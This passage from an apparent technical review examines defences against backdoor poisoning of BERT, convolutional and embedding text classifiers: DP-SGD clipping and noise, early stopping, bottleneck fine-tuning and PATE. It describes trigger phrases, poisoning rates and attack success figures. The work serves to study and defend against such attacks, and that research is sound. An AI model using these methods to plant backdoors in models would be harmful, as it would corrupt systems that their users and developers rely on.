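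### Why the defence failed on short questions

On TREC, neither clipping nor noise stopped the attack before BERT's accuracy fell sharply. With a clipping norm of 10⁻⁶, BERT still classified 92.8% of test questions correctly, but the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time. At 10⁻⁷, accuracy fell to 62.0%, and the attack still succeeded 16.0% of the time. With noise at σ = 0.5, BERT lost almost 15 points of accuracy, and the trigger still worked on 72.8% of the location questions.

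A model that gives every question the same answer has a calibrated rate of zero, so the zeros in the TREC rows do not show successful protection. In *Learning Question Classifiers*, Li and Roth sorted TREC's 500 test questions by answer type. The largest group, 138 questions, asks for a description, so a program that always answered "description" would be right 27.6% of the time. The convolutional network was right only 15.6% of the time with σ at 0.5 and 19.6% with σ at 1.

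The TREC measurements are coarse. Only 81 test questions ask for a location, the base class, so each one changes attack success by about 1.2 percentage points. A calibrated rate under 5% means the trigger added at most four misclassified questions.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the attack is harder to suppress on TREC because its questions are short, so the trigger makes up more of the text. The trigger, "differential privacy", accounts for about 15% of an average poisoned question, 3% of a DBPedia entry and 0.7% of an IMDb review.

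In the averaged-embedding model, this share counts twice if training adjusts the word vectors. The model averages a text's L word vectors, so the gradient for each trigger word's vector contains a factor of 1/L, and any change in that vector moves the average by 1/L of its size. The two factors multiply to 1/L². With the trigger included, L is about 13 for a TREC question and 294 for an IMDb review. If the model's error and its other weights are the same, one update on a poisoned question changes the model's response to the trigger, before clipping, about 500 times as much as one update on a poisoned review.

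This model's results without a defense fit the explanation. Attack success fell as the texts grew longer, from 98.7% on TREC to 90.9% on DBPedia and 38.6% on IMDb. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports a similar pattern for an attack that plants the backdoor in a pretrained model's weights. A single trigger was less effective on long IMDb reviews than on short texts, but with a trigger after every ten words, the attack worked about as well on IMDb as on a dataset of short reviews.

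Text length cannot explain everything, though. Even on IMDb, attacks on the undefended convolutional network and BERT succeeded about 90% of the time, yet the defence stopped them. The defence also reduced accuracy less on DBPedia, whose entries are much shorter than IMDb reviews.

Dataset size probably also affects how much the defence reduces accuracy. At a clipping norm of 10⁻⁶, the averaged-embedding model lost 1.9 points on DBPedia (560,000 training texts), 5.1 on IMDb (25,000) and 18.8 on TREC (5,452). The convolutional network lost 0.6, 4.2 and 12.8 points on the same datasets. TREC has both the shortest texts and the smallest training set, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of text length from that of dataset size. BERT lost only 3.0 points on TREC at the same norm, and the attack still succeeded almost every time, which suggests that a small dataset is not the whole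 reason for the losses. Training on a TREC-sized sample of DBPedia, or adding neutral text to the TREC questions, could separate the two effects.

### Triggers optimised against a model

For the white-box attack, Xu and colleagues found their three-word triggers with a gradient-based method from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019). In one of that paper's experiments, a trigger found this way reduced a clean model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second. Xu and colleagues used the same number of poisoned texts as before. They left out BERT because its vocabulary of word fragments would have required a different search.

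The table shows the clipping results, again with the setting that brought calibrated attack success under 5% for the least accuracy.

| Dataset and model | Undefended attack success | Clipping norm | Defended attack success | Accuracy | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, averaged embeddings | 32.3% | 10⁻⁶ | −2.2% | 82.2% | 5.7 |
| IMDb, convolutional | 84.8% | 10⁻⁶ | −1.1% | 83.2% | 5.2 |
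| DBPedia, averaged embeddings | 18.0% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0% | 97.6% | 0.7 |
| DBPedia, convolutional | 99.6% | 10⁻⁷ | −0.1% | 96.8% | 1.6 |
| TREC, averaged embeddings | 97.5% | 10⁻⁷ | −3.7% | 48.4% | 39.0 |
| TREC, convolutional | 100.0% | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0% | 35.8% | 54.4 |

The results resemble those for the neutral phrase, with slightly larger accuracy losses on IMDb. Xu and colleagues say that attack success fell much faster than accuracy. This holds for IMDb and DBPedia but not for TREC, where, for example, the convolutional network's accuracy dropped to 70.4% with noise at σ = 0.1, while attack success was still 95.1%.

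On DBPedia, the convolutional network needed a clipping norm a hundred times smaller to stop the optimised trigger than to stop the neutral phrase, although the attacker had changed only the trigger's words. A norm of 10⁻⁵ was enough against the neutral phrase, but the optimised trigger still succeeded 98.6% of the time at that norm and 76.8% of the time at 10⁻⁶.

With averaged embeddings, two of the optimised triggers made weaker backdoors than the neutral phrase, probably because they conflicted with the clean data. The IMDb trigger was "unfunny" written three times. That word is associated with negative reviews in clean training texts, but the poisoned examples had to train the model to treat it as positive. The DBPedia trigger was "company" written three times, and the poisoned examples had to make it indicate an educational institution. This conflict also explains how attack success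 on IMDb could fall to −7.7% at the strictest norm. Once clipping had suppressed the backdoor, "unfunny" helped the model recognise negative reviews.

On TREC, the trigger for the averaged-embedding model was "When When When", which probably favours the attacker. Questions that begin with "when" usually ask for a date, and dates belong to the number class that the attacker wants, so even a clean model might misclassify a question about a place if the trigger came before it. Wallace and colleagues controlled for this in their James Bond experiments by also testing an unpoisoned model on texts that contained the trigger, but Xu and colleagues subtracted only the poisoned model's errors on texts without the trigger. Some of the attack success that remained on TREC may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to the trigger words, which a defence against poisoned training data would not be expected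 to remove.

The published noise results for this attack contain errors. The two IMDb models have identical attack success rates at all eight noise levels, although their rates under clipping were very different, so at least one row must be wrong. The undefended results for the convolutional network on DBPedia and TREC also appear to be swapped. The noise table lists 90.2% accuracy for DBPedia and 98.4% for TREC, and the clipping table lists the reverse.

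The DBPedia figures are otherwise plausible. Noise appears to have been a poor defence for the convolutional network. At σ = 0.01, the attack success rate was 10.2% and accuracy was 95.9%. At σ = 0.05, the attack failed, but accuracy fell to 70.4%. Clipping stopped the same attack with accuracy at 96.8%.

### Clipping and noise together

Xu and colleagues also combined clipping with noise on BERT, using one pair of settings per dataset, and concluded that it is better to use both. The table gives accuracy followed by calibrated attack success for the neutral phrase. The last column shows the most effective setting with similar accuracy from their tests of clipping alone and noise alone.

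| Dataset | Clipping alone | Noise alone | Both | Best single setting at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | c = 10⁻⁴: 87.4%, 50.1% | σ = 0.005: 87.5%, 90.8% | 86.8%, 33.9% | σ = 0.01: 86.4%, 4.3% |
| DBPedia | c = 10⁻³: 99.1%, 99.4% | σ = 0.005: 99.1%, 99.2% | 99.2%, 44.5% | c = 10⁻⁵: 99.2%, −0.2% |
| TREC | c = 10⁻⁶: 92.8%, 95.1% | σ = 0.1: 87.2%, 80.2% | 87.4%, 30.8% | σ = 0.1: 87.2%, 80.2% |

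Each combination of clipping and noise worked better than the same level of clipping or noise alone. On IMDb and DBPedia, however, the levels combined were too weak to stop the attack on their own, and the attack still succeeded against the combination 33.9% of the time on IMDb and 44.5% on DBPedia. A defender would do better with a single stronger measure on these two datasets. Doubling the noise on IMDb, or clipping more tightly on DBPedia, would have removed almost all of the backdoor at nearly the same accuracy.

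The strongest evidence for the combination comes from TREC, where it held attack success to 30.8% with accuracy at about 87%. No single setting came close to that attack success rate at similar accuracy. The model was still more than eight points less accurate than with standard training, and almost a third of the attacks worked, so the combination improves on a failed defence but does not yet solve the problem. A search over more pairs of settings might find a better one.

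The comparison also does not hold the amount of noise constant, because the noise in DP-SGD shrinks with the clipping norm. The results at σ = 0 nearly match those at c = 1, which suggests that the noise-only runs used a clipping norm of about 1. If so, the noise in the combined run on IMDb was 10,000 times smaller than in the noise-only run, although both used σ = 0.005. The noise was the same size relative to the clipping norm, and the tighter clipping had also shrunk the gradients. The combined runs therefore cannot show how much a fixed amount of noise adds to the effect of clipping.

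### Choosing a setting without seeing an attack

The first two results tables show results for the best settings. Xu and colleagues could identify these settings because they knew the trigger and could measure attack success. A defender who does not know whether the data contain a backdoor can measure only ordinary accuracy, which hardly changes at the settings where protection begins.

On IMDb, raising the noise σ from 0.005 to 0.01 reduced attack success against BERT from 90.8% to 4.3%, while accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.4%. On DBPedia, the same change reduced attack success from 99.2% to zero, and accuracy was 99.1% at both levels. Clipping has a similar threshold. Lowering the clipping norm from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced attack success against BERT on DBPedia from 99.4% to −0.2%, while accuracy changed by a tenth of a point. A defender comparing these models on clean test data could not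 tell which of them contained a working backdoor.

Attacks on the simpler averaged-embedding model weakened more gradually than attacks on BERT. On IMDb, their success rate fell from 38.6% to 27.8%, 12.0%, 8.8% and 2.2% as the noise increased. Slightly too little noise still weakens the backdoor in this model, but it can leave BERT's intact.

Razmi and colleagues had the same difficulty with images and concluded that a defender who does not know the attack can hardly find the best norm. The problem is also common in other defences. Abad and colleagues found that most defences rely on settings chosen by experiment, without a clear strategy for an unfamiliar situation. When they ran defences at their default settings on several image datasets, attack success varied greatly between datasets.

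Defenders could poison a copy of their own data with a known trigger and tighten the clipping until that attack fails, but the resulting setting may not stop other triggers. For the convolutional network on DBPedia, a defender who tested the neutral phrase would have settled on a norm of 10⁻⁵, at which the optimised trigger still worked 98.6% of the time.

A more cautious defender could set a limit on accuracy loss in advance and use the strictest setting within it, which requires no information about the attack. With a limit of five points, Xu and colleagues' clipping results give the following calibrated attack success rates.

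| Trigger and model | IMDb | DBPedia | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral phrase, averaged embeddings | 6.7% | 0.4% | 62.9% |
| Neutral phrase, convolutional | 2.7% | −0.3% | 93.8% |
| Neutral phrase, BERT | −0.9% | −0.2% | 95.0% |
| Optimised trigger, averaged embeddings | 25.0% | −0.5% | 98.8% |
| Optimised trigger, convolutional | 17.5% | −0.1% | 97.5% |

The rule would have protected every model on DBPedia and given good protection against the neutral phrase on IMDb. Optimised triggers on IMDb would have kept some of their effect, and TREC would have had little or no protection. These results depend on how much accuracy loss the defender accepts. With a limit of only two points, clipping would have left the neutral phrase with a success rate between 16.1% and 51.6% on IMDb. The defender also loses accuracy whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, and cannot tell afterwards whether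 the protection was sufficient.

### Training time and privacy

The defence also lengthened training. With a clipping norm of 10⁻⁶, the nine models needed 28.7 epochs on average, compared with 8.9 for standard training. Xu and colleagues describe this as roughly 2.2 times longer, which is correct only for the increase, since the total is 3.2 times as many epochs.

BERT's increase was larger than the average, going from 2 epochs to 8 on IMDb, from 2 to 12 on DBPedia and from 3 to 32 on TREC. BERT is also by far the largest of the three models, so each extra epoch takes more computation. The epoch counts leave out the added time needed to compute a separate gradient for every example, which Razmi and colleagues call extremely slow. Still, any measure of the extra training is useful, since only about 5% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed reported how long their defence took to run.

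The extra epochs show that strict clipping slowed learning, which might itself explain some of the protection. Xu and colleagues stopped training BERT after two epochs without improvement and the other models after five. Wallace and colleagues had already proposed early stopping alone as a defence, because their sentiment model learned the backdoor more slowly than the task.

Although the method comes from differential privacy, Xu and colleagues do not report a privacy budget ε for any model. The settings that worked on IMDb and DBPedia would not have given a useful ε, because they used either clipping alone or a noise multiplier of at most 0.05. With a noise multiplier of 1, where the noise begins to mask single examples, BERT's accuracy was 72.8% on IMDb, 84.1% on DBPedia and 40.4% on TREC, but it was trained in batches of 32, which are small for private training.

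## Whether slower learning explains the protection

Strict clipping made Xu and colleagues' models train for more epochs, and it may have protected them simply by slowing their learning. A model that takes very small steps tends to learn the common patterns in its data first. If training stops before the model has learned a rule that only one review in 250 supports, the backdoor never forms. If slower learning does explain the protection, a lower learning rate or a shorter training run would protect a model just as well, without computing a separate gradient for every example.

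### What the clipping norm changes

Suppose every gradient in a batch of B examples is longer than the clipping norm c. Clipping replaces each gradient gᵢ with c·uᵢ, where uᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Without noise, a step of plain gradient descent is then

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηc · (1/B) Σ uᵢ.

Xu and colleagues lowered the clipping norm c by factors of ten, and their appendix lists a single learning rate η for each model. Once clipping affected every gradient, c would appear in the update only in the product ηc, so under plain gradient descent each further reduction would have had the same effect as dividing the learning rate by ten. This is an inference from the formula, and Xu and colleagues do not discuss it.

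Most of the norms that worked in Xu and colleagues' experiments are small enough for the argument to apply. *Automatic Clipping* reports that in earlier private training of language models, where a typical norm was 0.1, clipping affected 20% to 60% of gradients in three classification tasks and all of them in a text-generation task. The norms that stopped Xu and colleagues' attacks were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. At that level, almost every unclipped gradient would come from an example that the model already classified with near certainty.

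At larger clipping norms c, clipping also reduces the share of the update that comes from the examples with the longest gradients. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyse this as a form of re-weighting in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*. If re-weighting were the main protection, attacks should have weakened while c was still fairly large. But at c = 10⁻³, the backdoor attack on BERT still succeeded at least 88% of the time on all three datasets.

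Rehn and colleagues also warn that the learning rate often dominates training and masks the effect of other settings unless experimenters tune it together with them. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* similarly notes that accuracy can seem sensitive to the clipping norm only because experimenters did not adjust the learning rate.

Research on mislabelled data gives another reason to doubt that limiting gradients is enough. Menon and colleagues found in 2020 that gradient clipping alone does not make neural networks robust to wrong labels, according to *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022). *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) summarises their reason: in a linear model, clipping changes the loss function in a way that still lets outliers influence training. That work studied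 noisy labels in general, without a trigger, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

### The learning rates in Xu and colleagues' appendix

The appendix gives learning rates of 10³ for the two smaller models and 10⁴ for BERT. These are probably misprints for 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, which are common values, but neither the printed nor the corrected rates fit plain gradient descent across the whole range of norms.

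With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a clipping norm (c) of 10⁻⁶, each step could move BERT's parameters by at most 10⁻¹⁰. Eight epochs on IMDb take about 6,300 steps, so the parameters could move less than a millionth. BERT could hardly have learned to classify 80.8% of reviews correctly that way. A learning rate of 10⁴ would allow enough movement at that norm, but at c = 1 a single step could move the parameters by 10,000. That would destroy the pretrained model, yet BERT's accuracy at c = 1 was 88.2%.

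The paper's algorithm shows plain gradient descent, and the text attributes the longer training to slow convergence of "SGD", but the appendix doesn't specify the optimiser. Adam with the smaller learning rates would fit the results better. In theory, the clipping norm c cancels out under Adam, but Adam also adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor of each parameter's step to avoid division by zero. Once clipping makes the gradients smaller than this constant, the steps shrink with c, as they do under plain gradient descent.

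For BERT, a gradient of length c spread evenly over 109 million parameters has entries of about c/10,440. By this rough estimate, the constant would reduce Adam's steps to 91% of their usual size at c = 10⁻³, 49% at 10⁻⁴, 9% at 10⁻⁵ and 1% at 10⁻⁶. BERT's backdoor disappeared between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ on both IMDb and DBPedia, where the steps would have become much smaller. The use of Adam would explain why only extremely small clipping norms had any effect, though this match does not prove that Xu and colleagues used it.

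### Stopping training early

If slower learning explains the protection, stopping ordinary training early should also protect a model. Wallace and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, which they fine-tuned on 67,439 labelled film-review texts. They added 50 poisoned examples containing the trigger phrase "James Bond: No Time to Die". With full training, the attack succeeded every time and ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 points. But the backdoor developed gradually, while ordinary accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Stopping before accuracy peaked gave what they call a moderate defence, though the model was somewhat less accurate. They add that a defender who cannot measure the attack has no good way to decide when to stop.

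Wan, Wallace and colleagues measured the trade-off on a larger model in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They trained Tk-Instruct, an instruction-following model with 3 billion parameters, on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets with about 500 examples each. They added 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled positive. After ten epochs, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, averaged over 13 tasks it had not seen in training. After two epochs, it misclassified 21.4%, but validation accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten. Training for all ten epochs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵ reduced the attack's success to 29.9% but lowered accuracy by 8.0%.

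The losses on individual examples also show that the model learned the poison late. After two epochs, half of the poisoned examples were among the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss. After six epochs, a defender would have had to discard the 53.2% with the highest loss to remove half of the poison, because the model fitted the poisoned examples about as well as the rest.

Xu and colleagues' undefended BERT learned its backdoor much faster, in two epochs on IMDb. If its learning rate was 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate Wan and colleagues used, some of clipping's apparent benefit may come from correcting a rate that was too high.

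### Moderate fitting

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) propose in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* that fine-tuning on poisoned data has two stages. In the first, which they call moderate fitting, the model learns the main task and largely ignores the trigger. In the second, it learns both. They tried to keep RoBERTa in the first stage by reducing the number of epochs, the learning rate or the model's capacity to change.

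The researchers limited capacity by freezing the pretrained model, training small added modules, and passing all changes to these modules through one narrow layer, or bottleneck. Against nonsense trigger words in film reviews, shrinking the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 reduced the attack's success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

A fixed trigger sentence, which is closer to Xu and colleagues' trigger phrase, was harder to suppress. The table shows accuracy and then attack success for film reviews.

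| What they reduced | Loose setting | Tighter setting | Tightest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck size | 32: 94.6%, 100% | 2: 92.4%, 65.1% | 1: 92.8%, 42.2% |
| Epochs | 15: 94.6%, 100% | 2: 93.0%, 87.0% | 1: 90.8%, 35.2% |
| Learning rate | 2×10⁻⁵: 94.8%, 100% | 10⁻⁶: 93.0%, 94.1% | 5×10⁻⁷: 91.6%, 60.8% |

None of these settings came close to stopping the attack, although the strictest ones lowered accuracy by about two to four points. On IMDb, Xu and colleagues' clipping removed BERT's backdoor completely and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Different amounts of poison may account for some of the gap. When Zhu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples from 2.5% to 20%, attack success rose with the share. Xu and colleagues poisoned at most 0.5% of their data, and a rarer pattern should take longer to learn.

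Zhu and colleagues also showed that models learn rare examples later even when those examples are legitimate. They mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles, all correctly labelled, and trained one model to classify both. Lowering the learning rate from 5×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁷ reduced accuracy on the reviews from 94.2% to 91.9%, but accuracy on the news articles fell from 93.1% to 69.1%. A defence that slows learning can therefore harm performance on uncommon but legitimate texts with little change in overall accuracy.

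### When the model learns the backdoor first

The image study *Anti-Backdoor Learning* found the opposite order, with models fitting poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining and a low learning rate. A pretrained model already represents ordinary features well, so it has less to learn for the main task. In their image test under both conditions, the model learned the main task before it learned a small patch trigger. But neither training for fewer epochs nor lowering the learning rate stopped a trigger pattern blended into the whole image. Both measures also did little against a text trigger based on sentence structure in news articles.

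However, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* that a pretrained BERT learned the backdoor faster than the main task. They tested trigger words and a fixed trigger sentence in film reviews and, by default, poisoned 10% of the training data. They attribute the faster learning to the simplicity of the backdoor rule, since the model only has to notice the trigger and can ignore the rest of the review.

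They also tested three standard ways of training only a small part of the model. With the trigger sentence, the attack still succeeded between 87.8% and 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for full training. Zhu and colleagues had also found two of these methods inadequate, so they added the bottleneck. Wu and colleagues object that reducing capacity requires careful tuning for each attack.

A backdoor's rarity delays learning, but its simplicity speeds it up. Rarity seems to have mattered more with 50 poisoned examples among 67,439, while results with 10% poison varied between studies. An attacker may also be able to design poison that models learn quickly. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) found this for image poisons meant to ruin overall accuracy, against developers who simply kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

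### What slower learning leaves unexplained

Training length alone does not determine whether a backdoor forms. At c = 10⁻⁶, BERT trained for about 210,000 steps on DBPedia and saw poisoned texts about 6,000 times, but the attack failed. On TREC, it trained for only about 5,500 steps and saw poisoned texts about 800 times, yet the attack nearly always succeeded. The share of poisoned texts was about five times as large in TREC as in DBPedia, which fits the idea that models learn frequent patterns first, but TREC's shorter questions may also matter.

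Slower learning is a harder explanation to apply to noise. Noise averages zero, so under plain gradient descent it doesn't change the average step for a given set of gradients. Yet noise without tight clipping stopped attacks on IMDb and DBPedia. Under Adam, noise does slow learning, because it makes gradients look larger and so increases the number Adam divides each step by. Doubling the noise can at most halve the part of the step that comes from the data, but when Xu and colleagues doubled σ from 0.005 to 0.01, BERT's backdoor nearly disappeared on IMDb and DBPedia. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter, from 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁶, left attack success at 99.9% in Zhu and colleagues' test with the trigger sentence.

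If the optimiser was Adam, noise might have slowed learning more for rare words, such as the triggers, than for common ones. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of its gradient size. The parameters that represent the trigger words receive large gradients only when those words appear, so their average is small and Adam enlarges their steps. Noise reaches every parameter at every step, which would raise that average and shrink the steps. None of these studies tested this explanation, and it would not apply to plain gradient descent.

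### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experimenter could test the step-size argument by training BERT on the poisoned IMDb data with plain gradient descent and no noise, lowering c and raising η so that ηc stays constant. The update Rehn and colleagues used makes this easy because it already builds c into the learning rate. If the argument is right, attack success should stop changing once clipping affects every gradient. If attack success keeps falling, the clipping norm must matter in some other way. With Adam, the constant in the divisor would also have to shrink in proportion to c.

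The second part would compare clipping with ordinary training at equal clean accuracy. With a clipping norm of 10⁻⁵, BERT reached 84.8% clean accuracy on IMDb and had no measurable backdoor. The experimenter would train BERT without clipping at several learning rates and measure attack success when clean accuracy first reached 84.8%. If the backdoor were absent at that point too, slower learning would be enough to explain the protection; otherwise, clipping would have contributed something more. The experimenter would have to take measurements every few dozen batches because BERT learns quickly without clipping.

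Training the clipped model well past its usual stopping point would show whether clipping prevents the backdoor or only delays it. Noisy training needs the same two checks, since Xu and colleagues report the number of epochs for clipping but not for noise. Each setting would also need several runs.

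## Whether privacy or clipping gives the protection

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, concluded that differential privacy is not itself a defence against poisoning, and that DP-SGD's successes probably come from clipping. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers poisoned records as well as genuine ones, so if privacy gave the protection, any private training method should weaken poisoning attacks, even one that never clips a gradient. Oprea and Jagielski tested such a method and found that it did worse on the attacked inputs than ordinary training did.

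### Measuring harm from the attack and from the defence

The attack in their tests uses no trigger. The attacker picks one test example for the model to misclassify and replaces five training records with copies of it that carry the wrong label. Oprea and Jagielski measured the damage by the model's loss on the target example with its correct label. They defined vulnerability as

V = (L_defended, poisoned − L_ordinary, clean) / (L_ordinary, poisoned − L_ordinary, clean),

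where each L is the average loss on the target over many training runs. A value of 0 means that the defence fully undid the attack, and 1 means that it was no better than ordinary training. Above 1, the defence made the target worse off than having no defence would.

Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 0.10 on the target after clean training and 0.30 after poisoning. A defended model with a loss of 0.15 after poisoning then has a vulnerability of 0.25, and one with a loss of 0.90 has a vulnerability of 4. If the second model's loss were 0.88 without any poison, its vulnerability would still be 3.9. Vulnerability therefore includes harm from the defence itself, whereas the calibrated attack success rate subtracts errors that would happen without the trigger. Oprea and Jagielski justify including the defence's harm by arguing that a wrong prediction is equally wrong whether poison or privacy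 caused it.

Their other measure, friendly fire, covers the harm that a defence does to inputs nobody attacked:

FF = Pr[ℓ_defended − ℓ_ordinary > T].

Friendly fire is the probability that the defence raises the loss on an input by more than a chosen amount T, compared with ordinary training on the same data. An ideal defence has a friendly fire of 0.

### Privacy without clipping

To separate privacy from clipping, the pair used objective perturbation, a method from Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*. DP-SGD adds noise at every step, whereas objective perturbation changes the function that training minimises. For a linear classifier with weights w and n training examples, the new function is

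J(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w) + (Λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) b·w.

The first term is the average loss, and the second is a standard penalty on large weights. In the third, b is a random vector that the algorithm draws once, before training. b is equally likely to point in any direction, and it tends to be longer when ε is smaller. The algorithm then finds the weights that minimise J, with a slightly larger penalty if ε is very small.

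The method's privacy comes from the random vector b, which cancels the sum of the gradients of the data loss and the penalty at the minimum. If one record changes, a different b would give the same weights, but the lengths of the two vectors differ by at most 2. The distribution of b is wide enough that both are almost equally likely, so the trained model reveals little about the record. The full proof also accounts for the record's effect on the curvature of the loss.

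This argument requires a convex loss, for which every local minimum is a global minimum, and inputs of length at most 1. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its input multiplied by the error (ŷ − y). The error is at most 1 in size, so the gradient's length is also at most 1 and it needs no clipping. Oprea and Jagielski scaled every input to length 1 for both the private and ordinary models. As ε grows, the noise shrinks toward zero and objective perturbation approaches ordinary training, so any difference between the two models comes from privacy alone.

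### Stricter privacy made the targets worse off

The models were logistic regressions trained to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. The table shows how vulnerability varied between target digits.

| Privacy budget ε | Accuracy | Vulnerability, 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 10.41 | 27.28 | 88.02 |
| 1 | 94.9% | 9.14 | 16.52 | 57.76 |
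| 2 | 97.2% | 7.07 | 9.23 | 41.87 |

Stricter privacy increased vulnerability, and even at the loosest setting three quarters of the targets had a vulnerability above 7. Friendly fire also rose, with the median digit's chance of its loss increasing by more than 0.1 going from 19% at ε = 2 to 37% at ε = 0.5. On artificial two-dimensional points, the median vulnerability was much lower, at 4.32, 2.00 and 1.16 for the same three budgets.

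The size of the noise explains much of this. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the noise vector b has 784 entries. At ε = 1, the formula of Chaudhuri and colleagues gives b an average length of at least 1,568 and a standard deviation of at least 56 in any one direction. Five mislabelled copies of a digit can pull with a combined strength of at most 5, so the noise disturbs the prediction for the target far more than the poison does. With two-dimensional points, the average length of b can be as low as 4, which is consistent with the lower vulnerability there.

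The values are also high because the attack is weak. Five records among about 11,500 barely change an ordinary model's loss on many digits, so the denominator of V is small and any harm from the noise can make V very large. A vulnerability of 27 therefore does not mean that poison affected the private model 27 times as strongly as the ordinary one. Oprea and Jagielski say their result is compatible with a theorem of Ma, Zhu and Hsu in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), because that theorem compares only private models, with and without poison.

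The inputs most vulnerable to poisoning also tended to be the ones that private models misclassified most often. For 100 targets, the pair measured how much one poisoned record raised an ordinary model's loss and how often private models classified the unpoisoned target correctly. The correlation was −0.83 on MNIST, with the rise in loss on a logarithmic scale, and −0.96 on the artificial points. This is probably because these targets lie close to the boundary between the classes, where any disturbance can change the prediction. If so, a defence that works by disturbing the model would reduce accuracy most on the inputs that most need protection.

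### Clipping without noise

Oprea and Jagielski then trained on the same digits using DP-SGD with the noise multiplier set to zero, which leaves only the clipping. Ordinary training reached 95.7% accuracy.

| Clipping norm | Accuracy | Targets better off than with ordinary training | Vulnerability, 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | Under 25% | 1.09 | 5.67 | 21.06 |
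| 0.1 | 93.0% | 45% | 0.01 | 1.95 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 60% | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2.08 |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 50% | −0.57 | 0.94 | 3.50 |

At the three looser norms, clipping reduced accuracy only slightly and did better than ordinary training in 45% to 60% of cases. Some targets benefited a great deal while others were worse off, and at a norm of 0.05 most were worse off than with no defence. A negative vulnerability means that the poisoned, clipped model had a lower loss on the target than an ordinary model trained on clean data.

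This is modest evidence for clipping. The paper's appendix gives 20 target digits, so the three percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 10 targets, or 31 out of 60. That is close to the half expected by chance, although the low median at a clipping norm of 0.2 suggests that clipping does help there.

Friendly fire was also much lower with clipping. Its median was at most 0.03 at every clipping norm, even though any rise in loss above 0.01 counted. But percentiles can hide harm to a minority. At a norm of 0.05, friendly fire was zero for at least three quarters of the digits, yet accuracy fell by 7.7 points. Clipping stops a badly misclassified example from changing the model more than a slightly uncertain one does, so the model probably learned typical digits at the expense of unusual ones.

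The two experiments don't compare clipping and privacy on equal terms. Oprea and Jagielski list 100% accuracy for ordinary training in the first and 95.7% in the second, so the vulnerabilities have different baselines. They also didn't test whether adding noise to the clipped models made them more or less vulnerable. They therefore make a stronger case that privacy is not enough than that clipping gives the protection.

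Other studies provide some evidence that clipping gives the protection. Hong and colleagues found that clipping greatly weakened single-record attacks even without noise. Jagielski, Oprea and Jonathan Ullman also reported in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) that many poisoning attacks perform much worse under clipping.

Geiping and colleagues concluded the opposite from Hong's experiments, calling noise the key factor. In their own test of the defence, they kept the clipping norm at 1 and increased only the noise. They also clipped each batch's gradient as a whole instead of clipping each example's gradient, so the large accuracy losses they found mainly reflect the effect of noise.

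### Noise against a backdoor in photographs

Razmi and colleagues disagreed with Oprea and Jagielski after testing DP-SGD on an actual backdoor, the patch on CIFAR-10 photographs. They fixed the clipping norm at 1.2 and varied the noise. More noise lowered both attack success and accuracy. Because the norm stayed the same, clipping alone cannot explain the decline.

How much the protection lowered accuracy depended on the optimiser. Razmi and colleagues compared plain gradient descent at two learning rates with RMSProp, which, like Adam, scales steps by the size of recent gradients. Plain gradient descent weakened the backdoor more but also lowered accuracy slightly more. They think differences in noise, clipping norm and training settings explain why earlier studies disagreed about DP-SGD.

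The losses during training show the effect of noise more directly. Without noise, the loss on patched images fell below the loss on clean images within the first few epochs. With ε = 1, the loss on patched images was the higher of the two early in training. The group therefore suggests combining DP-SGD with early stopping. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) reports a similar pattern for poison meant to expose private training data. Under DP-SGD, accuracy on mislabelled poison stayed at the level of random guessing.

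*Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, each on their own data. It found that private training with ε = 1 weakened a backdoor, but warned that the noise may hide poisoned updates from other defences.

### Votes of separately trained models

Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which makes training private without changing any gradients. They used the version from Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*. It works as follows:

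1. The trainer divides the private data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each.
2. The teachers vote on the class of each example in a public, unlabelled dataset.
3. The algorithm adds noise to the largest vote count and discards the example if the result is below a threshold.
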